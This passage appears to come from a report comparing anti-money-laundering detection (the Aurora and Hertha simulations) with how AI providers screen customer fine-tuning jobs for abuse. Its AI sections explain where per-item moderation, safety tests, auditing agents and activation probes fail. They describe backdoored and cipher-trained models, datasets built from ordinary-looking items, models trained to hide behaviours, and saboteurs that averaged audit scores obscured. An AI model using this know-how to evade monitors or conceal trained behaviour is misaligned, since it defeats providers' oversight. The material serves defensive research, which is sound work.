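Within a single institution, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and the machine-learning models found more than twice as many. With data from all six countries, the graph neural network found about 80%.

The rise from 25% to 80% comes from both a better model and broader data, and the model accounts for a good part of it. The two effects are easier to separate in the number of customers wrongly flagged. Compared with rules applied within one institution, most of the models trained on labels wrongly flagged about 40% fewer customers with the same data, and about 75% fewer with national data. The rules also improved with national data. The logistic regression and the isolation forest gained little from the additional data, which the BIS Innovation Hub attributes mainly to its decision not to tune each model separately.

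Banks cannot send customers' payment data to a central database without protecting privacy, so the researchers also tested ways to do that. They first tried encrypting all the data in a form that allows calculations without decryption, but the encrypted files were too large to handle. They then encrypted only the personal details and added random noise to the payment data. With this protection, analysis of data pooled across all six countries still found about 75% of launderers and cut false positives by 80% compared with rules applied within one institution. Analysis of data pooled within each country found about 60% of launderers.

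In the most private arrangement, institutions did not share payment data, only what their models had learned from it. This found slightly less than 70% of launderers but cut false positives by only 40%, and it tended to identify individual launderers without the connections between them. Those connections matter to investigators, who want to know where the money came from as well as which accounts it passed through.

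These results come from a simulation that suited the method. All the simulated laundering moved through networks, many of which crossed borders, and the BIS Innovation Hub says it chose techniques that were "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project". Every institution recorded payments in the same format and no field was ever missing, whereas compliance officers had named poor data as the main reason link searches disappointed them. The models also learned from labels that were always correct, which no bank has. Aurora therefore shows that a wider view can reveal a lot about laundering that moves through networks, but it gives little evidence of how much real laundering moves that way.

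### Project Hertha

The BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England ran a harder test, Hertha, of whether the operator of a national payment system, which sees transfers between all its member banks, could help those banks find criminal accounts. The data were again simulated, this time from a model trained on anonymized British bank records. They covered 1.8 million personal accounts at eight artificial banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The researchers added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, some involving long chains of accounts and one with no network pattern.

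A bank could see everything about its own customers, including their cash and card transactions, while the payment system could see only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, with codes in place of names. Both used the same kind of machine-learning model. The researchers trained it on seven of the ten types of scheme and held back the other three to test it on patterns that were not in its training data. Each monitor flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts, so none could look better just by flagging more accounts.

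| Criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Banks, which had detailed data on their own customers, were slightly better at detecting criminal accounts than the payment system, which had limited data on everyone. When banks also used the payment system's scores, they found about 12% more criminal accounts, raising the share detected by five percentage points. The BIS Innovation Hub itself calls this improvement "material, but small". The gain was larger for new schemes, and the scores doubled the accuracy of detection for some schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks. They helped little with schemes that used few accounts or a mixture of cash and transfers.

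Hertha's gain is much smaller than Aurora's for several reasons. Hertha started from banks that already used machine learning, so its gain does not include the benefit of replacing old rules. Its wider view lacked the details that banks held. Hertha also included crimes that a network view does not help to find. Real banks that still rely on rules might gain more from better models than from pooling data.

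In the experiment, the share of false alarms also depended heavily on how many accounts the payment system flagged. Only 5% of the flags were wrong when it flagged the 500 riskiest accounts, but 73% were wrong when it flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the criminal ones. A bank that reports few false alarms may therefore be flagging only the easiest cases.

Detection worked much better with labelled examples of past crimes. On the payment system's data, a model trained on them found 39% of criminal accounts. A model that only looked for anomalies found 6%, and 92 to 95% of its flags were wrong. The anomaly detector did about as badly as the systems Furst wanted to replace, although Furst had recommended searching for hidden patterns without labels to reduce false alarms. Labels from known schemes helped even with unfamiliar ones, where the trained model found 31% and the anomaly detector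 5%.

Neither project included a monitor that examined transactions one at a time. Both compared ways of analyzing accounts and networks, so they cannot show how much banks gained when they first moved beyond transaction rules.

### Laundering that nobody finds

Researchers rely on simulations partly because nobody can calculate a bank's real detection rate without knowing how many launderers it missed. Suppose a bank correctly reports 400 launderers in a year. Its detection rate was 80% if it missed 100 others, but only 2% if it missed 19,600. Its alerts, reports and false alarm share would be the same in both cases.

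Studies of real bank data are limited by what the bank noticed. Jullum and colleagues (2020), in the *Journal of Money Laundering Control*, trained a machine-learning model on records from DNB, Norway's largest bank. The model judged individual transactions but also used the past behaviour of the senders and receivers, so it combined transaction-level and customer-level monitoring. It was trained on ordinary payments, alerts that analysts had dismissed and cases that the bank had reported, and it ranked transactions better than the bank's existing method did. The BIS Innovation Hub cites the study as evidence that training a model on different outcomes improves detection. But the model was predicting what DNB would report, so if the bank had never noticed some kind of laundering, the model would have learned to treat those payments as normal.

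Banks can learn something about what they miss by investigating a sample of the activity that fell just short of an alert, as most of the banks in EY's survey did. This helps them set alert thresholds, but it won't find schemes that look nothing like the ones the rules were written to catch. A random sample of all customers could in principle find them, but if one customer in 1,000 is a launderer, a bank would have to investigate 1,000 customers, on average, to find one. Its analysts might then not recognize the launderer, since every label in this field is uncertain, as INFORMS points out.

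### Does laundering fall?

Ronald Pol argued in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy barely affects criminal finance. Estimates of how much money the authorities recover support this view: Europol puts the share at less than 2% of illicit flows, according to the BIS Innovation Hub, and the Institute of International Finance, a lobby for financial firms, wrote in American Banker's *FinCEN files underscore urgency of AML reform* that the system catches as little as 1%. Both figures are uncertain because governments can only guess the total amount of illicit money, but that guess would have to be many times too high for the authorities to be recovering most of it.

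These low figures don't show that banks detect only 1 or 2% of laundering. After an alert, the bank has to file a report, an agency has to read it and open a case, and a court has to order the seizure of money that may have left the country. A monitor could find half of all criminal accounts, as in Hertha, and the authorities could still recover almost nothing.

Defenders of the policy reply that recovered money is the wrong measure. Some criminals may give up a scheme because they expect a bank to notice it, and nobody records the crimes this prevents. Others carry on at greater cost. In Aurora's simulated layering schemes, the sum shrinks at every layer because the launderer has to pay the people whose accounts it passes through. If monitoring forces real launderers to use more accounts, they lose money even when the police recover none of it. Reports can also help convict people of other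 crimes, such as tax fraud or drug trafficking, and totals of confiscated funds don't include the resulting prison sentences.

This is a good reason not to judge the policy by its recovery rate alone, but it does not show that the benefits are large. People who split their deposits have plainly noticed the reporting threshold, and most of them are avoiding a report rather than giving up the money. When monitoring moves laundering to another bank or another method, the first bank's figures improve, but total laundering may stay the same. Pol's claim that the system takes little money from criminals is well supported. It is still unclear whether they would launder much more without it.

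Measuring how well transaction monitoring works would require comparing similar places with and without it, which is difficult because most countries have adopted similar rules. A small comparison might be possible using FinCEN's order lowering the cash-reporting threshold for money services businesses in some zip codes near the Mexican border, since the threshold stayed the same elsewhere. If cash transactions fell only in the zip codes under the order, that would be evidence that reporting changes behaviour. Researchers would still have to find out whether the customers who left were launderers, and whether they had just gone to businesses outside those zip codes.

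## What do AI providers check when a customer fine-tunes a model, and what do those checks miss?

An AI provider can check for abuse at more points than a bank can. It can scan the training data, test the finished model, and moderate prompts and answers once the model is in use. Egler and colleagues list all three among current defences. OpenAI and Microsoft describe checks at every stage, while Google and Amazon write mainly about monitoring models in use. Providers have good reason not to publish everything, because abusers can read it too, so they may run checks that their documents don't mention.

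### Before training

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to training a model on scores instead of example answers, describes an automated screening that every training set must pass. The screening begins when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the file. A file can hold up to 50,000 examples, and large files take longer to screen. Once a file has passed, the customer can use it again without waiting.

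Like the customer in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer in another forum thread, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, had data that passed OpenAI's public moderation tool but failed this screening. The developer asked whether the fine-tuning check was stricter or added up small risks across the whole file. If OpenAI does add up risks, it is already judging whole jobs as well as individual items. Another customer complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after the customer had paid to perfect it.

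Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry service and runs its own checks on them. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models a customer could tune, lists four kinds of harmful content the scan looks for: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the fine-tuning job fails, Microsoft tells the customer which kinds the scan found. Customers cannot change the scan's thresholds, though they can adjust the content filters on a finished model.

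### After training

Testing the finished model can catch damage that nobody could have predicted from the data. OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, including threats, sexual content involving minors, and advice on committing crimes. If too few of the model's answers pass to meet a category's threshold, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. OpenAI applies the same test to supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary kind that uses example answers. If a customer pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job to use the partly trained model, OpenAI screens that version too.

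Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and scores the answers for the same four kinds of harm as in the data scan. It does not store the training data for this evaluation. According to Microsoft, the service logs only whether the customer may deploy the model.

This protects customers' privacy but limits what Microsoft could learn from an account's history. If a customer submits five versions of a model and only the fifth passes, the log would show four refusals and a pass. It would not show whether the scores improved steadily as the customer cleaned up the data, or whether the fifth version scored just under the threshold.

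Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional automatic evaluation after training. This may help an honest customer notice a problem, but a provider can't rely on it because the customer can skip it.

### While the customer uses the model

OpenAI said in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them, but it gave no details of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a more specific procedure for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk. If an organization repeatedly sends high-risk requests, it receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model.

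This is account-level monitoring, since a single request does not lead to a ban. OpenAI also lets a business attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole business. It currently uses these blocks for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, and it cannot reverse a block on an individual identifier. It is unclear how much of this applies to fine-tuned models, because customers have mostly tuned older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

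Microsoft has published the procedure that most resembles a bank's. Classifiers first label harmful content in a customer's prompts and the model's answers and rate its severity. A second system then scores the customer's overall pattern of use, based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is getting worse and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get around the model's safeguards, count as a sign of intent. An AI model usually reviews the flagged material, and a Microsoft employee may look at it if the automated review has too little confidence in its result.

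If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. Customers with highly confidential data can apply to opt out of human review and the storage it requires. Microsoft acknowledges that opting out may make its detection less accurate.

Google also runs safety classifiers and, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, may log prompts when they find suspicious activity that needs investigation. If logging starts only then, investigators will have little earlier activity to compare with the suspicious activity.

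Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock, and the records it keeps depend on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps flagged prompts and answers for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, although some business customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Banks keep records for much longer, and the garden centre with regular deposits of $9,000 could clear itself only because its bank had years of its history.

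When AWS finds a possible violation, it emails the customer about it and may suspend a customer who does not reply. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes a similar process for customized versions of AWS's own models. In this process, classifiers look for recurring harmful behaviour, but AWS does not store the prompts or answers and no human reads them. The monitor can therefore record that a customer's activity looked harmful several times, but nobody can check later whether it was.

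Amazon also makes some decisions based on who the customer is. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that organizations with an approved business need could adjust two models' moderation settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. Controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. This is a simple form of know-your-customer policy, because AWS will allow text from one organization that it blocks from another. A similar exception for training data would have helped Ayala, whose organization needed violent examples to build a classifier.

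A provider cannot monitor how a fine-tuned model is used once the customer downloads it and runs it elsewhere. Tinker, the fine-tuning service that Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, lets customers train models whose weights are already public and download the results. The company can monitor activity on Tinker but not the use of downloaded models, so for those it has to rely on what it knows about the customer and the training.

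OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon already review accounts, but they describe this as a review of prompts and answers. None of their published procedures adds a customer's training files and refused fine-tuning jobs to the same record. Microsoft already scores trends and intent, and it could apply the same approach to a series of fine-tuning jobs if it kept more than the verdict on each job.

### The end of OpenAI's self-serve platform

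OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its published timeline. On May 7, 2026, it barred organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job from creating one. On July 2, it extended the ban to organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027.

OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, along with customers' fine-tuned copies, so a customer who fine-tunes one on January 6 may have only eight days to use it. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running longer. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

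OpenAI said it was shutting down self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models follow instructions much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The quoted passage does not mention abuse, and there is no need to assume that abuse was the real reason. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, also thinks fine-tuning is becoming less common because it is more expensive, riskier and slower than the alternatives.

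Sawers notes that companies can still tune Google's Gemini and, through Bedrock, Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft planned to keep customers' tuned GPT-4o models running until March 31, 2027, and to run tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after training ends. Laurie Voss, who works for a company that sells AI monitoring tools, argues that a few specialist firms are training models more than ever while everyone else has moved to better prompts and tools. If Voss is right, providers will have fewer fine-tuning customers and will find it easier to get to know each one.

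Under the staged closure, only organizations that have recently used a fine-tuned model have been able to create jobs at OpenAI since July. OpenAI therefore has a history for each of them that it could examine before accepting the next dataset.

### What per-item moderation does well

The strongest argument for scanning each training example is that software can do it automatically before training begins, while a person who spent ten seconds on each example would need about 139 hours to read a full file of 50,000. The scan also needs no customer history, so it works on a customer's first day and does not require the provider to store anyone's data.

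Scanning the training data also blocks the easiest form of abuse, which needs only a handful of openly harmful examples. If the scan reliably catches those examples, an abuser has to disguise the data, which takes more skill and effort. If the abuser gives up at that point, the provider has prevented the abuse with very little work.

Per-item checks also make rejections easier to explain. If a provider can point to the line that broke a rule, as Microsoft did for Ayala, the customer can remove it or argue that it is legitimate. An account-level score based on months of activity would be much harder to explain or contest. But per-item moderation has this advantage only when the provider reports what it found, and several of OpenAI's customers had to guess what was wrong with their data.

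The scan's accuracy varies with the kind of harm. OpenAI has published scores for omni-moderation, the classifier behind its public moderation tool. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. This area is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the classifier is set to catch more and more of the harmful items.

| Category | Score on text |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 |
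| Violence | 0.875 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 |
| Violent illicit acts | 0.725 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |

The classifier scores much better on sexual and violent content than on instructions for self-harm or illicit acts. This weakness matters for fine-tuning because a main worry is that the model will learn to give dangerous instructions. Some of the difference may come from the test data, though, because this measure tends to be lower for categories with few harmful examples. The developers' complaints also suggest that OpenAI may use a different classifier for training files.

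### When every example looks ordinary

A better classifier would help with the weaker categories, but no classifier can solve the problem of an abusive dataset that contains only ordinary examples. Suppose a rule that judges each item on its own flags a share f of the items in legitimate datasets and a share d of those in an abusive dataset. If the abusive dataset contains the same kinds of items in the same proportions as the legitimate ones, the rule must flag both at the same rate, so d = f. To reject half of the items in the abusive dataset, the provider would also have to reject half of the items in legitimate datasets.

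The problem still arises if the two kinds of dataset differ slightly. Let δ be the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the share of items that belong to any one group, however the group is defined. For any per-item rule, the share d of abusive items it flags is then at most f + δ, where f is the share of legitimate items it wrongly flags. If δ is 5 percentage points and the provider will accept wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate items, it can catch at most 6% of the abusive ones.

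The premise has to be stronger than "every item is typical of legitimate use". An abusive dataset could consist entirely of ordinary chemistry homework. Each item would be typical, but few legitimate datasets contain nothing else. If chemistry homework makes up 2% of legitimate items, a rule that flags it would catch the whole abusive dataset with a false positive rate of only 2%.

Chemistry teachers would bear all the false alarms, and the rule would flag every item they submit, just as it does for the abuser. More generally, if an abuser's data match those of some group of honest customers, a per-item rule can catch the abuser only by flagging that whole group too. A low average error rate could hide this, because most customers would never notice the rule.

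A provider can detect small differences between items more easily by counting flags across a whole job. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of items in legitimate datasets and 2% in abusive ones, and each dataset has 1,000 items. The classifier is nearly useless for judging a single item, but it will flag about 10 items in a typical legitimate dataset and about 20 in an abusive one. If the provider refuses any job with more than 15 flags, it will stop about 85% of the abusive jobs and wrongly refuse about 5% of the legitimate ones.

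This calculation assumes that honest customers are all alike and that flags within a dataset are independent. But a crime novelist's dataset might contain hundreds of flagged items, so the provider would need to know something about the customer to interpret the count. If the abusive items match the legitimate ones exactly, their expected number of flags will match too. The provider would then need evidence from beyond the items themselves, which might come from an AI auditor, a probe of the tuned model's internal activity or a monitor that keeps a record of the customer's earlier jobs.

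*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies et al., 2025) found that earlier attacks used samples that were easy to flag, but that defences which look for individual harmful examples or prompts are fundamentally limited in what they can prevent. This shows that the problem is real, but not that it is common. Checking each example can still catch openly harmful data. It can often catch data disguised without much skill too, because some of the examples will probably look odd.

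The providers' guides give no figures for how many abusive jobs they catch. Such figures would not show how many they miss, because a provider has no record of abuse it fails to detect. If a provider relies on per-item checks, nearly all the abusive datasets in its records will contain bad items, even if many abusive datasets contain none.

Most attempts at abuse are probably crude, and per-item moderation probably stops many of them. But the few people who can build a dataset of ordinary-looking examples may also be best able to do serious harm with the resulting model. If so, the share of attempts a provider stops would overstate the share of harm it prevents.

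### Safeguards lost by accident

Per-item checks also miss the accidental damage that harmless data can do to a model. The 2023 research behind the Stanford HAI brief found such damage with images as well as text. A content scan has nothing to flag in a set of maths problems, so the provider has to test the model to find the damage.

Those tests are less stable than a simple pass or fail suggests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, made using two general-purpose datasets. The researchers varied the content of the training data, the random seed (which fixes the chance elements of training), and the temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into each answer). Every factor affected the safety measurements, often substantially. Two customers could train the same model on the same data with otherwise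 the same settings and get different safety scores because their seeds differed.

A limited number of test questions adds uncertainty. Suppose a provider asks a model 200 questions in one category and blocks it if more than 10 answers are harmful, so the threshold is 5%. A model with a long-run rate of harmful answers of 4% should pass but has about an 18% chance of failing, while a model with a rate of 6% should fail but has about a 34% chance of passing. More questions would reduce these errors but would not remove the variation between training runs.

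Customers sometimes see inconsistent results. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a forum thread, a developer reports failing OpenAI's tests after retraining with the same dataset, seed and settings that had previously passed. The dataset contained questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, so the fault was probably in the testing and not the customer's model.

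Retrying raises a model's chance of passing. If the model with the 6% rate has an independent 34% chance of passing each time, a customer who submits it three times has about a 71% chance of passing at least once. An honest customer might retry because they assume the first failure was a mistake. If the provider judges each attempt separately, it could approve a model that it had already refused once or twice. Keeping the earlier scores would let it combine them into a better estimate.

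A failed test should not count heavily against a customer who was unlucky or careless. According to its guides, OpenAI sensibly tells customers which categories failed and suggests using that information to decide what to change before retraining. Microsoft similarly asks customers to review their data and resubmit.

A provider could also reduce the damage during training. Egler and colleagues mention adding safety data, such as examples of the model refusing harmful requests, to the customer's data. The provider wouldn't have to judge the customer's intentions to do this. Stanford HAI warned in 2024 that no method could guarantee that a customized model would stay safe, but a method can help honest customers even if it doesn't stop a determined abuser. If fewer honest customers failed the safety tests by accident, a failure would be stronger evidence that something was wrong with the account.

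## Can a whole fine-tuning job be judged before the model is released?

Before releasing a fine-tuned model, a provider can audit the whole job, using the full dataset and the models before and after training. The safety tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe cover fixed categories of harm, whatever the customer's data contains. An auditor who has read the data can choose better test questions. For instance, if a dataset repeats an odd phrase, a standard test will probably never include that phrase, but the auditor can put it in a prompt and see what the model does.

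### How the auditing agent works

Egler and colleagues built such an auditor from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, by giving it instructions and tools but no special training. They chose it over the larger Opus 4, whose safeguards made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. The auditor decides for itself which tools to use and in what order, but its work has five main parts:

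1. It reads training examples, one at a time.
2. It requests a summary of the whole dataset. A smaller model reads the examples in batches of 100 and copies out any that look suspicious, and a second pass condenses the results.
3. It forms a theory of what the data might teach, then sends the same prompts to the original and fine-tuned models to see whether they respond differently.
4. It runs a safety test of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. It can adapt the test to conditions that the data suggests, and write short programs to help.
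5. It writes a report with its evidence and a risk score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 2 means minimal risk, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic safety failures.

The provider then picks a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as abusive. The auditor assumes that the original model was safe, so it looks only for harm that the fine-tuning added.

### Eight abusive models and five legitimate ones

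The team tested the auditor on 13 models fine-tuned from OpenAI models through OpenAI's service. Eight were abusive, including models that misbehaved only when given a particular instruction or signal, models that exchanged harmful content in disguised form, and one whose training data looked harmless to a reader.

In another abusive dataset, only 1% of the examples contributed to the abuse. The rest came from a popular public dataset, in which OpenAI's moderation tool flags about 11% of examples, including a harmless reflection on death. The tool flagged none of the examples that contributed to the abuse, so a provider that deleted every flagged example would have removed only data unrelated to it.

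The five legitimate models were hard cases too. Two were trained on general-purpose instructions, and the other three on protein data, Kashmiri texts, and insecure code written for teaching. The researchers audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the auditor | Abusive audits flagged at a 1% false positive rate | At a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
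| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard safety test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summaries | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and the ability to run programs | 56.2% | 60.1% |

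Questioning the models was nearly useless when the auditor had not seen the data, because the auditor had no basis for choosing questions. Reading the data was the most useful single tool. With all the tools together, the auditor caught each of the eight abusive models at least some of the time, and did worst on the one whose data showed no sign of harm.

The auditor could often explain what a dataset was for, in addition to flagging it. These explanations would help a provider's staff check a flag and give an honest customer something specific to dispute.

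### When more tools make an audit worse

When the auditor was given summaries as well as the data, questions and adapted test, detection fell from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false positive rate but rose slightly, from 57.6% to 59.5%, at a 5% rate. The auditor still noticed abuse, but it gave a few legitimate jobs scores as high as those of the abusive ones. A provider that allows very few false alarms must set its threshold above those scores.

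In Egler and colleagues' tests, a better-equipped auditor found real but minor weaknesses in legitimate models. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or helpful. The auditor also gave the protein model high scores because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A sufficiently skilled auditor can get even a harmless model to misbehave, so it has to judge whether the fine-tuning caused the misbehavior.

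Tools can also make an auditor miss more. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, and not to admit to them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. When the investigator could also adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest, the figure fell to 22.3%. With the best tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, the figure was 58.0%.

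The same study found that some tools produced good evidence that the investigator then failed to use. The investigator might ignore a tool, lose the useful results among irrelevant ones, or never connect them to a theory of what the model was doing. A provider therefore has to test the complete auditor, on both legitimate and abusive jobs, rather than choose tools by how well each works alone.

### How much one false alarm can prove

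The auditor's false positive rate is 1% because one of the 100 audits of legitimate models scored 9 or more. If a second had done so, a provider that insisted on 1% would have had to raise its threshold to 10, where the auditor flagged only 6.2% of audits of abusive models instead of 56.2%. The large differences between rows of the table may partly reflect the same sensitivity to one or two scores.

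The 100 audits were not independent, because they covered only five models. Auditing the Kashmiri model 20 times shows how much the auditor's score varies for that model, but gives little evidence of how the auditor would score a poetry model or a tax model. Even if the audits had been independent, one false alarm in 100 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%.

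Even if 45% of legitimate jobs were of a kind the auditor regularly flags, a random sample of five legitimate jobs would include none of them about one time in 20. The true share is probably much lower, since the researchers deliberately included difficult legitimate models. But they set the threshold on the same audits they used to count false alarms, which tends to make false alarms look rarer than they are. The trial shows that the method can separate these 13 models fairly well. A provider would need to audit jobs from hundreds of different customers to know the method's false positive rate, which matters a great deal at the scale of a commercial service.

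The detection rate is uncertain for similar reasons. It is an equally weighted average over eight models that the researchers chose, and real abusers may favour the kinds that are hardest for the auditor to detect. The researchers tried to distract the auditor and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated opponent might succeed.

### Pooling several audits

Two audits of the same job can produce different scores, so the researchers also tried combining audits. Ten auditors separately examined a job, using only the data and both models' answers to their questions. A supervising auditor, who had access to their full records, then read their conclusions and investigated further before giving the final score.

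Pooling ten audits caught 49.4% of abusive cases with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. The advantage was smaller at a 5% false positive rate, where pooling caught 55.8% and a single audit 40.4%. This suggests that pooling helped mainly by correcting the occasional audit that gave a legitimate job a very high score. It would not help much with an error that all ten auditors share, such as mistaking an unfamiliar scientific dataset for false medical advice.

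A single audit with these two tools took about 24 steps over several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits would therefore cost about $10, or 8% of the price of the job, plus the cost of the supervising auditor's work. The auditor that caught 56.2% costs more per audit because it also uses summaries and safety tests, but the researchers do not give its price.

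Pooling can also lose evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audits that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. They fine-tuned three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign ones for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then had two hours to work out which models were which.

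The researcher identified all five correctly, but the agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but when it combined thousands of them, ordinary erratic behaviour obscured the clear cases. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

Averaging suits a model that constantly behaves a little badly, but it can hide one that misbehaves rarely but seriously. Egler and colleagues' supervising auditor partly avoided this problem because it had only ten reports to read and could go back to the full records. A provider with longer audits could have a person read the worst few transcripts. These saboteurs made no effort to hide, though, so the test shows that a human and an agent together can catch obvious cases.

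### Reading the model's internal state

An auditor that only talks to a model has to ask the right question to expose harmful behavior. A provider can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced CIFR, a benchmark for one family of abuse, in which the customer trains a model to understand harmful requests in coded form. The benchmark also includes ordinary fine-tuned models to measure false alarms. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the copies' activations. The probe takes one layer's activations at the end of a prompt, multiplies each by a learned weight, and converts the sum into a probability that the prompt is harmful.

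The researchers trained a single probe on eight of these copies, four legitimate and four abusive. They then tested it on seven kinds of code, three of which were not in its training data.

| Monitor | Share of coded harmful prompts caught, by kind of code |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% on six kinds, 0.2% on the seventh |
| A separate, more capable model told to watch for codes | 100% on five kinds, 81% and 46% on the others |
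| The fine-tuned model asked to check its own prompts | 87% to 99.9% |
| The probe | 97% to 100%, and above 99% on all but one |

The researchers describe the probe's false positive rates as low to moderate. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, but adding even one family of codes to its training data improved it sharply. Labelled examples of known laundering schemes similarly helped Project Hertha's models find new ones.

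The benchmark may make the task look easier than it is. Every prompt the researchers sent to the abusive models was both coded and harmful, so a probe that had only learned to recognize coded text would have scored as well as one that recognized harm. Such a probe would wrongly flag few customers, since not many have an honest reason to talk to a model in code, but the 99% figure may not carry over to other kinds of abuse. The researchers also did not test the probe against anyone trying to evade it.

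CIFR's probes work while the customer uses the model, so they are a second line of defence after release. In principle, a provider could run one before release on the prompts an auditing agent writes for its tests. Egler and colleagues suggest adding probes to their auditor's tools but did not try it.

*CANARY* is designed for use before release. It runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and measures how their activations differ. A second network, trained on the original model, separates the difference into features, and CANARY discards those that mostly reflect writing style. The remaining features give a score for the job, which the provider compares with the score of a model fine-tuned on clean data. The provider doesn't have to label any examples as harmful or guess what the abuser will ask.

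In the main experiment, CANARY perfectly separated clean models from models whose training data contained 1% harmful medical advice. A method that checked the models' answers for harm detected nothing until the share of harmful data reached 7.5%. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random text did not raise CANARY's score.

That result comes from one kind of harmful data and a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. CANARY did somewhat worse on at least one of the three other small models tested. It also needs a suitable clean model for comparison. For medical advice, the researcher could train one on harmless examples from the same field, but a provider would need some equivalent for every kind of work its customers do.

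### Asking what the training changed

Several 2026 methods try to describe what a model learned, which gives a provider more information than a score. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a small add-on that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. When attached to a new fine-tuned model, the add-on often makes that model describe what it has learned, even if it was trained quite differently from the copies.

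The researchers tested this on nine models fine-tuned with the kind of abuse that CIFR covers. None of the nine resembled the copies used to train the add-on. A program summarized each model's answers as five guesses about what the model had learned. The five guesses included a correct one in 57.8% of attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded for seven of the nine models. The answers included statements that the models would comply with harmful requests, but no mention of the code.

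The 57.8% result is not directly comparable with the auditing agent's 56.2%, because the two measure different things. Shenoy and colleagues allowed five guesses and included no legitimate models in this test, so it has no false positive rate. They acknowledge that the add-on often makes models report behaviours they do not have. In a related test, models that were hiding their abilities reported something like this in 33% of answers, but models with other hidden behaviours also did so in 15.8% of theirs. At present the method is better suited to giving an auditor leads to check than to deciding whether to release a model.

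*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer could use the change in a model's weights, the parameters that training adjusts, to judge a fine-tuning job. A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and produced a one-page list of the words whose use the training had affected most. The reviewer read this list, six example tasks and a short statement of what the fine-tuning was meant to achieve, then decided whether the model had learned anything else that mattered for security.

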